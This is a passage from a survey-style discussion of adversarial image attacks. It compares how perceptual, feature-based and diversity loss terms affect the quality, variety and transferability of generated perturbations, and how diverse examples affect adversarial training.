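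| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 25.9 | 0.323 | 96 | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 23.3 | 0.124 | 49 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 89.9% | 22.3 | 0.235 | 97 | 19.0% |

DiffAttack and GI-FGSM are the most useful pair to compare because their success rates are nearly the same. DiffAttack has almost twice the squared error, but people took its images for originals three times as often. PSNR is misleading here, since P2FA has the best score but was the attack people detected most easily. Ranking the four attacks by FID gives the same order as ranking them by human judgment. DiffAttack also ranks best by LPIPS, but the other three are in the reverse order. With only four attacks and eight participants, this is weak evidence that FID is the better guide.

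LTA's images look less impressive. Its perturbations are smooth and mostly low-frequency, but people still judged 81% of its images to be modified, about the same share as for GI-FGSM. So smooth perturbations can be easy to notice, which is consistent with SSAH's approach of concentrating changes in fine detail.

LTA also has a different budget from the pixel-based attacks. Its nominal limit is 16 out of 255, but exceeding it only adds a penalty to the loss. An image that stayed within 16 everywhere would have a PSNR of at least 24.0, so LTA's average of 22.3 means many of its images break the limit. Varying the nominal limit from 4 to 32 had almost no effect on its success.

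The wavelet-VAE attack of Xiang and colleagues also changes an internal code, but only the part that represents an image's fine detail. It leaves the coarse part of the image unchanged, much as SSAH's loss encourages. The attack limits changes to the code but not to the pixels. Against VGG-19, its FID was about 1.4, compared with 4.0 for PGD, and it succeeded slightly more often. Against DenseNet-201, PGD had a marginally better FID. These results show that an attack can do well on FID and LPIPS without a pixel limit, but Xiang and colleagues report no pixel distances, so it is unclear how much the attack changed the pixels.

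### Removing unnecessary changes afterwards

The images can also be improved without changing the training loss. In *Method for Improving Quality of Adversarial Examples* (2022), Nguyen, Do Minh and colleagues showed that many of the changes in an adversarial image can be undone without removing the wrong label.

The simplest way to find unnecessary pixel changes is trial and error. The procedure restores a small group of changed pixel values to the original and runs the classifier again. If the classifier still outputs the wrong label the attacker wanted, the restored values stay. Otherwise, the procedure puts the changes back. After covering the whole image, it repeats the process with groups half the size.

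Finding unnecessary changes by trial and error takes many queries to the classifier, so Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to predict them. This network removes most of the unnecessary changes at once, and trial and error finds the rest. For about 1,000 handwritten digits generated by an ATN, Baluja and Fischer's pixel-wise generator, the combined method took 21.5 seconds, compared with 120 seconds for trial and error alone.

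The slightly modified ATN still had an L2 penalty in its loss, but the clean-up reduced the number of changed values by 95% on the digits and 86% on small colour photographs, and the L2 distance by 60% and 68% respectively. The penalty had evidently left a lot of distortion that was unnecessary for the attack, perhaps because a generator can't fine-tune each output.

Changing fewer pixels doesn't necessarily make an image look better. Suppose an attack changes 100 pixels by 10 each, and the clean-up restores 84 of them to their original values. The L2 distance falls from 100 to 40, but the remaining 16 pixels are still off by 10 and may stand out as isolated specks. Nguyen and colleagues show examples that look cleaner, but they report no perceptual metric or human ratings, and they tested only one pair of classes in each dataset.

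The method is also less suitable for attackers who rely on transfer, because it keeps removing changes for as long as one particular classifier gives the wrong label. The final image may therefore only barely fool that classifier and could easily fail against another. The trial-and-error step also queries the classifier for every new image, while a trained generator otherwise doesn't need those queries.

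## Does a perceptual or feature-based loss by itself give more diverse adversarial examples?

A perceptual or feature-based loss probably doesn't give more diverse adversarial examples by itself. A perceptual loss lets a generator produce a wider range of adversarial images without a penalty, but it doesn't reward the generator for varying them. Feature-separation losses, which push an image's features away from their clean values, don't seem to produce variety either. Two well-known generators trained this way add nearly the same pattern to every photograph. These conclusions are tentative, because most researchers have judged diversity by looking at a few example images.

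### Three kinds of diversity and how to measure them

A simple measure of diversity across input images is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the perturbations for two images, taken over many pairs. It is 0 if the generator adds the same pattern to every image and about 1 if the patterns are unrelated.

However, comparing perturbations pixel by pixel can overstate their diversity. The perturbation (−10, 10, −10, 10) is the same checkerboard as (10, −10, 10, −10) moved by one pixel, but their cosine similarity is −1, so they would count as extremely diverse. Comparing frequency spectra avoids this problem because a spectrum discards position.

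Researchers can measure diversity across noise draws by running the generator many times on the same image with different random inputs and averaging the distance between pairs of outputs. A generator without a random input always scores zero. Larger perturbations can be further apart, so a fair comparison needs the same perturbation budget for every generator.

For label diversity, a plain count of the different wrong labels gives too much weight to rare ones. Suppose 1,000 adversarial examples produce ten wrong labels, but 991 of them get the same one and the other nine labels appear once each. The count is ten, just as it would be if each label appeared 100 times. A better measure is the effective number of labels,

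exp(−Σ p log p)

where p is the share of examples that get each label. It gives 10 for the even split and 1.07 for the lopsided one.

An attack can do well on one kind of diversity and badly on another:

| Attack | Across inputs | Across noise draws | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed universal perturbation | None | None | Possibly many |
| Generator of Mopuri and colleagues | None for a given draw | Yes | Possibly many |
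| ATN trained for one target class | Possible | None | One |

A universal perturbation is the same for every image, but the classifier may still give different images different wrong labels. This also applies to each perturbation produced by Mopuri and colleagues' generator. An ATN has no random input and targets only one wrong class.

### The case for a perceptual loss

A perceptual loss is zero for every image with the same features as the clean image, while a pixel-wise loss is zero only for an exact copy. There can be many images with the same features. VGG-16's fifth block outputs fewer numbers than a colour photograph contains, so different images must sometimes produce the same output. This could let a generator fool the classifier in different ways for different images or noise draws.

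Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN*, make a related argument about a defence, a generator called ATGAN that is meant to clean up adversarial images before a classifier labels them. Its loss includes the feature reconstruction loss of Johnson and colleagues, a discriminator term and a classification term. They argue that the perceptual loss makes the output look like the clean image without matching it exactly. The classifier therefore trains on extra variants of each image, much as it would with data augmentation such as flipping and cropping.

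ATGAN did well in some tests. On MNIST, it and an ordinary classifier were both trained on adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 0.3. When tested with changes of up to 0.45, ATGAN labelled 95.2% of the images correctly and the ordinary classifier 5.0%. With changes of up to 0.3, the ordinary classifier was slightly better, at 99.9% against 97.0%. Results on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 were mixed. When both models were trained with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255, ATGAN was less accurate at every attack strength tested.

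These results don't show that the perceptual loss increased variety. Wang, Jin and colleagues don't test ATGAN without this loss or measure how much its outputs vary, and they also credit the discriminator with the augmentation effect. They compute the perceptual loss on the loss network's first convolutional layers. Images that match at an early layer tend to look almost identical, so the loss probably leaves the generator little freedom to vary them.

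ATGAN's generator also has no random input, so at any point in training it gives only one output for each adversarial image. The variants arise because the generator's weights and the attacks change during training. A generator with a pixel-wise loss would produce variants in the same way.

### A test with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and a perturbation changes them by d1 and d2. The classifier gives the wrong label whenever d1 is at least 1.

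A pixel-wise loss of d1² + d2² has a single best solution, (1, 0). If the loss network has one feature, the sum of the two pixels, then the perceptual loss is (d1 + d2)², which is zero whenever the changes cancel. The attack succeeds with zero perceptual loss at (1, −1), (2, −2) and any other (t, −t) where t is at least 1. So the perceptual loss does allow more solutions, as claimed.

A generator can reach the lowest possible loss by using just one of these solutions. Suppose training starts from no perturbation and the attack term switches off once d1 reaches 1. The attack term raises d1 to 1, and the perceptual term lowers d2 until the two changes cancel, so training always ends at (1, −1). Starting at (3, 0) would lead to (1.5, −1.5) instead, so separately trained generators could find different solutions. But perturbation generators usually start with outputs close to zero.

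With some attack terms, the loss keeps falling as d1 grows, so training pushes the perturbation to the edge of the budget. If each pixel can change by at most 3, the only best solution is (3, −3). If each can change by at most 1, (1, −1) is the only solution the budget allows.

Adding a pixel-wise penalty also leaves a single best successful perturbation. With a weight of 0.1 on d1² + d2², it is about (1, −0.91). In practice, generators often combine the two kinds of loss. NullSwap and ID-Eraser, the two face-protection generators trained with LPIPS, also include a pixel-wise squared error.

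The argument still holds if the generator takes a random input. The generator could use the noise to set t, which would give different outputs without raising the perceptual loss. It could also ignore the noise and output (1, −1) every time, with the same loss. Moving away from (1, 0) raises the pixel-wise loss, but in some directions it doesn't raise the perceptual loss. This might make a separate diversity term more effective, but it doesn't replace one.

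The example also shows that a pixel-wise loss can give diversity across inputs. Suppose the attack on a second image needs d2 to be at least 1. The best perturbations for the two images under the pixel-wise loss are (1, 0) and (0, 1), two unrelated patterns. With the perceptual loss and a budget of 1, they are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the same pattern with the signs reversed. In both cases the perturbations differ because the classifier responds differently to the two images.

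Real networks have far more solutions than this, but training doesn't necessarily find a variety of them. Mopuri and colleagues observed that earlier methods for making universal perturbations gave very similar results on repeated runs, even with a different starting point or order of training images. They warn that a generator trained only to fool the classifier might learn a limited set of perturbations. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018), which also trains a generator of universal perturbations, adds a diversity term to keep the generator from producing only one strong perturbation.

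### The same loss with different diversity

Baluja and Fischer's experiments suggest that the similarity loss alone doesn't determine diversity. All their ATNs used pixel-wise squared error, but the ones that redrew the photograph produced outputs that looked diverse, while the outputs of the ones that generated a perturbation were largely repetitive.

Baluja and Fischer point to a photograph of a space shuttle that a generator redrew to make the classifier label it a zebra. The generator had made the lines on the tarmac darker and more organic, a little like a zebra's stripes. In another photograph, a few orange dots on a dog's face were enough for the classifier to label the image a volcano.

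The perturbation generators put roughly the same pattern in the same place on every image, usually along the edges or in the corners. Baluja and Fischer suggest that a pattern there is less likely to disturb the classifier's other top labels, which ATNs are trained to preserve. If so, the repetition would come partly from the attack term. But they also trained one network design with the same loss to output either a perturbation or a whole image, and the two versions behaved very differently. The type of output therefore seems to have mattered more than the similarity loss.

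The comparison has two weaknesses. Baluja and Fischer judged diversity by eye, and their gallery mixes several network designs and four target classes, so some of the visible variety comes from differences between generators, not from one generator altering different photographs in different ways. They did choose the images at random from the successful examples rather than picking only the most striking ones.

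Second, a generator that redraws an image also makes ordinary copying errors, which follow the edges in each photograph. Suppose a generator adds the same faint pattern, (2, −2, 2, −2), to two four-pixel images. It also makes one edge pixel 10 too high in each, the first pixel in one image and the last in the other. The total changes are (12, −2, 2, −2) and (2, −2, 2, 8). Their cosine similarity is only 0.15, so the perturbations appear diverse even though the adversarial pattern is identical. A fairer test would first subtract the errors that the same network makes when trained only to copy.

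### Diversity from changing the features directly

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, also claim to generate diverse examples without a perceptual loss. Their method, LAD, makes adversarial examples for training a more robust classifier. It first trains a generator to reconstruct the original image from a classifier's features, using a pixel-wise loss (mean squared error for MNIST).

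To make an adversarial example, LAD changes the features and then runs the generator on the result. It finds the direction of change by fitting a linear boundary between two classes in feature space, then moves the image's features across that boundary. With z for the clean features, the output is

G(z + εβd)

where d is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, β is a set of weights that gives some features more influence, and ε sets how far to move. Different values of ε give different images from the same original.

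Zhou and colleagues compared LAD's digits with those from two attacks that work on pixels, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. They describe LAD's examples as more diverse and the others as noisy with repeating patterns, and they credit the difference to changing features instead of pixels. Like Baluja and Fischer, they relied on example images and didn't measure diversity. Their later paper, *LADDER* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2022), repeats the claim after comparing more methods, again using example images.

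Some of LAD's variety may come from changing what the image shows. When Zhou and colleagues moved the features of a handwritten 0 towards those of a 5, two images near the boundary became ambiguous to people. At large ε, the attack succeeded almost every time, but an image that looks like a 5 isn't an adversarial example of a 0. A measure of diversity should therefore exclude images that people no longer recognise as the original class.

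LAD also produced some label diversity. When Zhou and colleagues moved a handwritten 1 towards the 7s, the classifier called some of the images 3. People would probably have called one of these images a 7, so the diversity partly reflects the same ambiguity.

Another possible test is whether training on the examples protects a classifier against other attacks. After training on LAD's examples, the classifier's accuracy rose from 1.8% to 21.7% on images from the fast gradient sign method and from 8.7% to 39.9% on images from JSMA. Against PGD, a stronger iterative attack, it rose from 0.6% to only 9.4%. These gains could be because the examples lie near the class boundary rather than because they are diverse.

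In the more recent *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) get variety by sampling from a distribution of images of one concept instead of starting with a single photograph. Their adversarial images keep the concept but vary in pose, viewpoint or background. They report more diverse examples than traditional attacks produce, but their attack also permits much larger changes to the original image, so comparing diversity alone isn't entirely fair.

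### Why feature attacks repeat one pattern

The clearest evidence about feature-separation losses comes from *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025), which examined two generators, LTP and BIA. LTP is trained to maximise the squared distance between clean and adversarial features, and BIA is trained to minimise their cosine similarity. Both generators take the photograph as input, so they could produce a different pattern for each one, but they produced nearly identical patterns whatever the photograph showed.

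To find out why, Nakka and Alahi measured how much LTP changed each channel of the layer it attacks in VGG-16. One of the 512 channels changed greatly and a handful changed moderately, but about 424, or 83%, were largely unaffected. They then generated an image that strongly activates each of the eight most affected channels. All eight showed similar circular textures, which matched the pattern that LTP adds to photographs.

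The squared distance allows this because it depends only on the sum of the squared changes. Changing one channel by 10 gives 10² = 100, and changing four channels by 5 each gives 4 × 5² = 100. LTP's loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't push the generator to spread the changes across channels.

A generator trained to maximise squared feature distance may have a reason to concentrate its changes in one channel. If it can change the channels by a total of 20, splitting this equally among four gives a squared distance of 100, while putting it all into one gives 400. Whether a generator can shift change between channels this freely depends on the network. Where it can, the squared distance favours changing whichever channel is easiest to move.

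BIA's loss has a similar bias. Suppose four channels each have a clean value of 1. Raising one of them by 10 lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.63. Raising two by 10 lowers it only to 0.77, and raising all four leaves it at 1, because the features still point in the same direction. With 512 equally active channels, raising one far enough could lower the similarity to about 0.04. BIA's generator can therefore lower its loss almost as far as possible by exciting a single channel.

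This explains why the damage is concentrated within one image, but not why the pattern is the same in every image. The pattern probably repeats because a circular texture excites the same channel in almost any photograph. Once the generator has learned to produce the texture, it can use it in every image, and neither loss penalises the repetition.

### One generator per channel

Nakka and Alahi's method, NAT (Neuron Attack for Transferability), trains a separate generator for each channel. The generator for channel j learns to maximise

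‖φʲ(x) − φʲ(x′)‖²

where φʲ gives the values of that channel alone. The loss is the same as LTP's, except that the generator can no longer succeed by changing a different channel.

Training 512 generators on all of ImageNet would take a lot of compute, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each one on about 3% of the images, which took 15 minutes per generator. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled another classifier, DenseNet-121, and then trained the best 40 on the full dataset.

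They tested these generators on 5,000 photographs and 41 classifiers, with a perturbation limit of 10 out of 255. The table gives the average fooling rates. With ten or forty attempts, NAT uses a different generator for each one, and an attack on a photograph counts as successful if any attempt fools the classifier.

| Attack | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient models |
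|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2% | 16.0% | 27.2% |
| CDA | 60.9% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| BIA | 64.8% | 18.9% | 32.7% |
| LTP | 71.5% | 15.5% | 35.4% |
| NAT, one attempt | 84.0% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| NAT, ten attempts | 93.9% | 44.9% | 74.1% |
| NAT, forty attempts | 96.2% | 53.5% | 79.1% |

With one attempt, NAT beats LTP by 12.5 points on convolutional networks. This suggests that concentrating on a well-chosen channel improves transfer, but the result is not evidence of diversity because it involves only one generator.

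DenseNet-121 was used to select the generators and is also one of the 16 convolutional targets, which could have inflated this result. But NAT leads LTP by only 6.4 points on that classifier, so excluding it would slightly widen the average gap. Of the 40 fully trained generators, 37 beat the earlier methods with a single attempt, so the advantage doesn't depend on selecting one unusually good generator.

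The rise from 84.0% to 93.9% with ten attempts is better evidence of diversity, because ten identical generators would have stayed at 84.0%. But several different attempts can raise the success rate of any method, and Nakka and Alahi gave the earlier methods only one attempt. A fairer comparison would also give LTP ten attempts, for example by training ten generators from different starting weights or on different layers.

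The gains also show how much the generators overlap. On transformers, one attempt succeeds 25.0% of the time. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once on about 94% of photographs, but the actual figure is 44.9%. Some overlap is inevitable because some photographs are harder to attack than others, but Nakka and Alahi also acknowledge that some of their generators target similar textures.

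NAT's individual generators further support the idea that LTP attacks essentially one kind of texture. Nakka and Alahi note that the patterns of LTP and BIA resemble those of NAT's generator for channel 241. That generator's fooling rates are also close to LTP's on several classifiers: 66.7% against LTP's 68.5% on ResNet-152, 85.7% against 84.6% on DenseNet-121, and 57.0% against 60.2% on MobileNet. The generators for many other channels transfer better. The one for channel 391 was the best on 23 of the 41 classifiers, and the best generator varied among the rest.

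NAT's diversity therefore comes mainly from having many generators. Each generator still specialises in the texture that disrupts its own channel, and Nakka and Alahi don't measure how much its pattern varies between photographs. An attacker who picked one of the forty generators at random for each photograph would have forty possible outputs for the same image, which is roughly like having diversity across noise draws.

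This kind of diversity is most useful to an attacker who can try more than once. Wang and colleagues benchmarked the Attentive-Diversity Attack and concluded from its results that varied perturbations offer only limited gains against transformers. But their success rate counts each adversarial image separately, so it doesn't measure how often a second pattern works where the first one failed.

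## What does make a generator's outputs diverse, and what does it cost?

A generator's outputs vary most reliably when it takes a random input and its loss rewards it for using that input. In the clearest experiment, a stronger reward produced more varied wrong labels but made the attack succeed less often. Researchers hope that variety will help adversarial examples transfer, or make classifiers trained on them more robust. The results are mostly encouraging, but many of these methods also make the attack stronger, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit comes from diversity.

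### How NAG rewards different outputs

NAG, the generator of Mopuri and colleagues, turns ten random numbers into a universal perturbation. At each training step, it usually makes 32 perturbations from different random inputs. Mopuri and colleagues add one to each of 32 photographs, then shuffle the perturbations so that every photograph gets a different one, and add them to the clean photographs again. Each photograph then has three versions: the clean one and two with different perturbations.

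The attack term uses the clean version and the first perturbed one. It is

−log(1 − q)

where q is the probability that the classifier still gives to its original label after the perturbation. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the term falls from 2.30 to 0.11.

The diversity term compares the two perturbed versions:

−λ × d(φ(x + δ), φ(x + δ′))

Here δ and δ′ are the two perturbations, d is a distance and λ is the term's weight. Both perturbations go on the same photograph because two different photographs would be far apart even with the same perturbation.

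Mopuri and colleagues settled on a version in which φ gives the classifier's class probabilities instead of middle-layer features, and d is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The term therefore rewards different patterns only insofar as they lead to different predictions. If the classifier assigns all its probability to "jigsaw puzzle" for one pattern and to "maypole" for the other, the distance is 1. If it assigns all its probability to "jigsaw puzzle" for both, the distance is 0, however different the patterns look.

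This reward levels off quickly as the number of wrong labels grows. Suppose the generator can make the classifier give a photograph any of K wrong labels, all equally likely, and the classifier always assigns one label a probability of 1. Two random draws give different labels with probability 1 − 1/K, so the average distance is 0.5 for two labels, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Adding ninety labels to the first ten therefore raises the average distance by only 0.09.

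The diversity term also doesn't require both perturbations to change the label. If one leaves it at "panda" and the other changes it to "maypole", the distance is still 1, and only the attack term discourages the failed perturbation.

### What the variety costs

Mopuri and colleagues trained three generators against ResNet-50 with different values of λ. They measured label diversity by counting how many labels account for 95% of the classifier's predictions on 50,000 perturbed photographs.

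| Diversity weight λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

The first tenfold increase in the weight added 62 labels and lowered the fooling rate by 2.4 points. The second added only 33 labels and lowered it by 10.4 points, so the fooling rate fell about eight times as much per added label. Mopuri and colleagues used a weight of 1 in their main experiments. They don't report a generator trained without the term, so the table shows the effect of changing the weight but not of removing the term.

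The label count is also an imperfect measure of diversity. If its definition is taken literally, it includes photographs whose labels the attack failed to change, and those labels come from across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A weaker attack could therefore score higher without producing more varied outputs, which might explain some of the rise from 315 to 348.

The count also mixes variety across photographs with variety across noise draws. On another classifier, VGG-F, the count was 257 for NAG and 173 for the original universal-perturbation method, which produces one fixed pattern per run. NAG's figure averages the predictions for ten perturbations, so if the 173 comes from a single perturbation, the averaging could explain part of the difference.

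Interpolating between random inputs gives better evidence of variety across noise draws. Mopuri and colleagues took two random inputs and generated perturbations at ten points on the line between them. The patterns changed gradually from one to the other, and the fooling rate stayed high. NAG seems to have learned a continuous range of patterns, because a generator that had memorised a few would probably jump between them. Surprisingly, increasing the random input from ten numbers to 50 or 100 barely changed the fooling rates and made the patterns look less varied.

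Mopuri and colleagues also computed the diversity term at different layers of VGG-F. The average fooling rate over ten runs was 93.9% with the fourth convolutional layer, 94.8% with the fifth and 93.6% with the class probabilities. They chose the class probabilities because those patterns looked the most varied by eye. However, they used Euclidean distance for the two convolutional layers and cosine distance for the probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer.

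NAG's perturbation budget is fixed, so increasing variety lowers its fooling rate. An attack without a fixed budget can gain variety by lowering image quality instead. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) presents ARGUS, a tool that tests classifiers by changing an image's latent code. On CIFAR-10, larger changes raised its label-diversity score from 4.1 to 8.9 but lowered SSIM from 0.91 to 0.66. At that SSIM, some images may no longer clearly show the original object, in which case a different label isn't necessarily a mistake.

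### Pixels, features or attention?

NAG's perturbations don't depend on the photograph. In *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022) trained a generator that takes both a photograph and a list z of 16 random numbers. They tried the diversity term of their method, the Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA), on pixels and on features.

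ADA normally computes the term on what Kim and colleagues call attention. They take the features from the surrogate's last convolutional layer and weight each channel by how strongly it affects the score for the correct class. They also normalise every channel, because otherwise the generator disturbs only the few channels with the largest values. Nakka and Alahi later found a similar concentration in LTP, which has no such normalisation.

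With A for the attention, and x′₁ and x′₂ for the outputs from two random inputs z₁ and z₂, the generator learns to maximise

cross-entropy + 10 × ‖A(x′₁) − A(x)‖ + 1000 × ‖A(x′₁) − A(x′₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

The first two terms are attack terms, and the third is the diversity term. Dividing by the distance between the random inputs means the output should change in proportion to the input. Two inputs that are 2 apart and give an attention distance of 6 receive the same reward as two that are 1 apart and give a distance of 3.

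For the comparison, Kim and colleagues kept the attack on attention but moved the diversity term. They trained against Inception-ResNet v2 and measured success on four other classifiers. The last column shows success against a single classifier formed by averaging the four classifiers' probabilities.

| Diversity term computed on | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2 | VGG-16 | Four combined |
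|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 76.3% | 79.0% | 73.8% | 88.2% | 74.8% |
| Features | 76.5% | 85.2% | 76.7% | 88.4% | 82.5% |
| Attention | 85.2% | 89.4% | 80.7% | 89.4% | 85.9% |

Applying the loss term to features instead of pixels raised attack success by 7.7 points on the combined classifier. On the separate classifiers, the average gain was only 2.4 points, most of it from Inception-v4. Applying the term to attention worked better than applying it to features on every separate classifier.

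However, these results are success rates, and Kim and colleagues don't measure how far apart the outputs were. The pixel version may well have produced the most varied patterns, because a generator can increase pixel distance by flipping the sign of noise in regions that the classifier hardly responds to. This adds variety without affecting the attack. A feature-based term only rewards differences that change the network's features. The weight of 1,000 may also suit attention better than pixels, since the distances have different scales, and Kim and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted it. So the experiment suggests that diversity in features is more useful for transfer, but it doesn't show that feature-based terms make the outputs more diverse.

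Feature-based diversity terms also work in ordinary image generation. *PAPT++* (2026) describes an image generator that tended to draw eyeglasses from the front, with similar frames and blurred backgrounds. The paper's diversity term penalises similarity between images of the same class, measured on features from the pretrained network DINOv2. With this term, the example images varied in viewpoint, frame shape and lens colour. An adversarial-example generator with a budget of 10 out of 255 can't change the viewpoint, and it can vary its outputs far less in these ways.

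### Rewarding entropy

Another kind of diversity term rewards entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, use it to learn a distribution of perturbations for each image. The method looks for the distribution p that maximises

average classification loss under p + λ × entropy of p

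Dong and colleagues show why the entropy term is necessary. Without it, the best distribution puts all its probability on the single most damaging perturbation, because the average loss can't be larger than the largest loss. If three perturbations raise the classifier's loss to 5, 4.9 and 1, the first gets a probability of 100%, although the second is almost as damaging.

With the entropy term, the ideal probabilities are proportional to exp(loss/λ). For λ = 1, the two strong perturbations get about 52% and 47%, and the weak one gets about 1%. If λ is too large, the weak one becomes common as well.

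Dong and colleagues give each pixel value a distribution with its own mean and spread. A random draw u from that distribution becomes a perturbation of ε × tanh(u), which always stays within the limit ε. The entropy includes the term log(1 − tanh²(u)) for each value, which is −0.29 at half the limit and −3.9 at 99% of the limit. Maximizing entropy therefore pushes the perturbation away from the limit, where many attacks put most of their changes. This could weaken the attack if λ is large.

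Over 100 CIFAR-10 test images, with a limit of 8 out of 255, the average L2 distance between two perturbed versions of the same image was 1.95 for the learned distributions and 1.56 for PGD started from different random points. For scale, two unrelated patterns that moved every pixel value up or down by the full 8 would be about 2.46 apart. The two attacks were about equally strong against an adversarially trained classifier, which correctly labelled 50.03% of images under PGD and 49.97% under the learned distributions.

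This measurement is better controlled than most in this literature because it compares diversity directly at the same budget and nearly the same strength. But it uses pixel distance, so noise that has no effect on the classifier would count as diversity. The distributions also came from optimising each image separately.

Dong and colleagues also built two generator versions. One takes an image and outputs the means and spreads. The other takes an image and random noise and outputs a perturbation directly. The entropy of its outputs has no exact formula, so they maximise a lower bound instead. The generators were about as strong as PGD against robust classifiers. Against an ordinary classifier, they left 9% to 10% of images correctly labelled, while PGD and the per-image distributions left none. The paper doesn't report pairwise distances for the generators.

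### Randomness and variety without a diversity term

A random input alone doesn't guarantee variety. The generator of Hayes and Danezis turns 100 random numbers into a universal perturbation. In the survey *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues describe its loss, which has an attack term and a penalty on the size of the perturbation, but no diversity term. They list greater diversity as an advantage of the method, yet the generator could output the same pattern for every random input without raising its loss.

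*AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li) uses randomness in two places, the generator's input and its internal code. The input is the original image with an extra channel of faint noise. An encoder turns this input into a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and a decoder turns a code drawn at random from these distributions into an image. The loss has an attack term aimed at the two least likely labels, a pixel-wise L2 term, a discriminator term and a term that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

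The last term stops the randomness from disappearing. With a mean of zero, the term is 0 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 1.8 when the standard deviation is 0.1. But it acts only on the codes, and the loss does not reward the decoder for turning different codes into different images.

In a plot of the classifier's features, AdvFoolGen's images were spread out between the classes, while images from the Carlini and Wagner attack formed a tight cluster. Ding and colleagues also found little overlap between images from generators saved at different stages of training. Neither result shows how much one generator's outputs vary for the same photograph.

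AdvFoolGen's images are visibly altered, and its initial fooling rate on CIFAR-10 was 68.5% to 78.4%, compared with 82% to 100% for five other attacks. After the target classifier was retrained on each attack's images, AdvFoolGen still succeeded 27% to 58% of the time, and the others less than 10%. However, Ding and colleagues gave the retrained classifier an extra class for AdvFoolGen's images and counted every image outside that class as a success, so even an image given its correct original label would count as one.

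Variety can also come from outside the loss. *Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) lists using several generators as one architectural way to diversify a GAN's images, and Nakka and Alahi similarly trained one generator per channel. An attacker could also vary where each generator may change the image, for example by letting one alter any pixel and another only the pixels along the object's outline.

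Restricting which pixels each generator can change makes their perturbations different by design. If two generators never change the same pixel, the cosine similarity between their perturbations is 0, even if both use the same texture. The drawback depends on how much the attack relies on the excluded pixels. A thin outline contains few pixels, which limits the attack under a strict budget, so the generator may need larger changes there.

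### Does diversity improve transfer?

NAT's results showed that varied perturbations help an attacker who can try more than once. A diversity term could also lead training to better perturbations, making even a single attempt more likely to succeed.

Kim and colleagues argue that the diversity term helps attacks transfer to other classifiers because it makes the generator explore alternatives. Without it, they say, an attack that always moves in the direction of steepest gain settles on a perturbation that fits the surrogate too closely. Success on other classifiers generally rose as they increased the term's weight to 1,000 and fell beyond that. However, a weight of 100 raised success against Inception-v4 but clearly lowered it against the other targets.

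They also compared how far ADA and FIA, a per-image attack on important features, moved the features of the original image. FIA moved them further on the surrogate (0.978 on average, against 0.859 for ADA), but ADA moved them further on a different classifier (0.963 against 0.693). FIA therefore seems to fit the surrogate more closely. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, though, because the two attacks differ in many other ways and the distance from the original image measures strength.

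ADA's success rate on the combined targets was 1 to 11 points higher than FIA's for all four surrogates. But in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which also includes transformers, ADA fell well behind LTP and CDA, which have no diversity term. A diversity term can therefore matter less than the attack term and the choice of target.

NAG's perturbations also transferred better than older universal perturbations. NAG had the higher fooling rate in 33 of the 36 surrogate-target pairs tested, which included pairs where the surrogate and target were the same classifier. NAG also used a different attack term, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity either.

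Some papers use "input diversity" to mean random changes to the image, such as resizing, during a per-image attack, rather than variety in a generator's outputs. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing can help or hurt transfer. Resizing can make attacks built on robust surrogates look weaker than they are.

### Does training on diverse examples make a classifier more robust?

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a classifier's training data. If the examples are all alike, the classifier may learn to resist only those. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on examples from a version of the fast gradient sign method labelled 79.9% of images correctly under that attack, but 0.1% under another attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

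In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016), Rozsa, Rudd and Boult made several adversarial versions of each MNIST digit by moving it towards different wrong digits. They also made stronger versions by extending each perturbation 5% past the point where the label changed. They then continued training a classifier on each set of examples.

| Added training examples | Error on clean digits | Error on adversarial digits |
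|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94% | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.79% | 31.1% |
| Towards the five most likely wrong digits | 0.72% | 21.5% |
| Towards all nine wrong digits | 0.68% | 21.1% |
| Towards all nine, 5% stronger | 0.67% | 14.9% |

Rozsa and colleagues conclude that greater diversity improves the results, but the strength of the perturbations seems to have mattered more than the number of directions. Going from five directions to nine reduced the error on adversarial digits by only 0.4 points, while making the perturbations 5% stronger reduced it by 6.2. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is uneven, because the nine directions supplied about 340,000 training images, many more than one perturbation per digit could, and 12 of the 14 types of adversarial digit in the test set came from their own method.

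In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang and colleagues (2019) repeatedly applied a generator with a random input and trained classifiers on its outputs. The classifiers became more robust to various attacks. Jang and colleagues describe the perturbations as both much stronger and more diverse than those of earlier generators, so here too either property could explain the improvement.

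Dong and colleagues come closer to separating diversity from strength, since their distributions are more varied than PGD's examples but about equally strong. The table compares classifiers trained on their distributions with classifiers trained on PGD's examples. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack in the test. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

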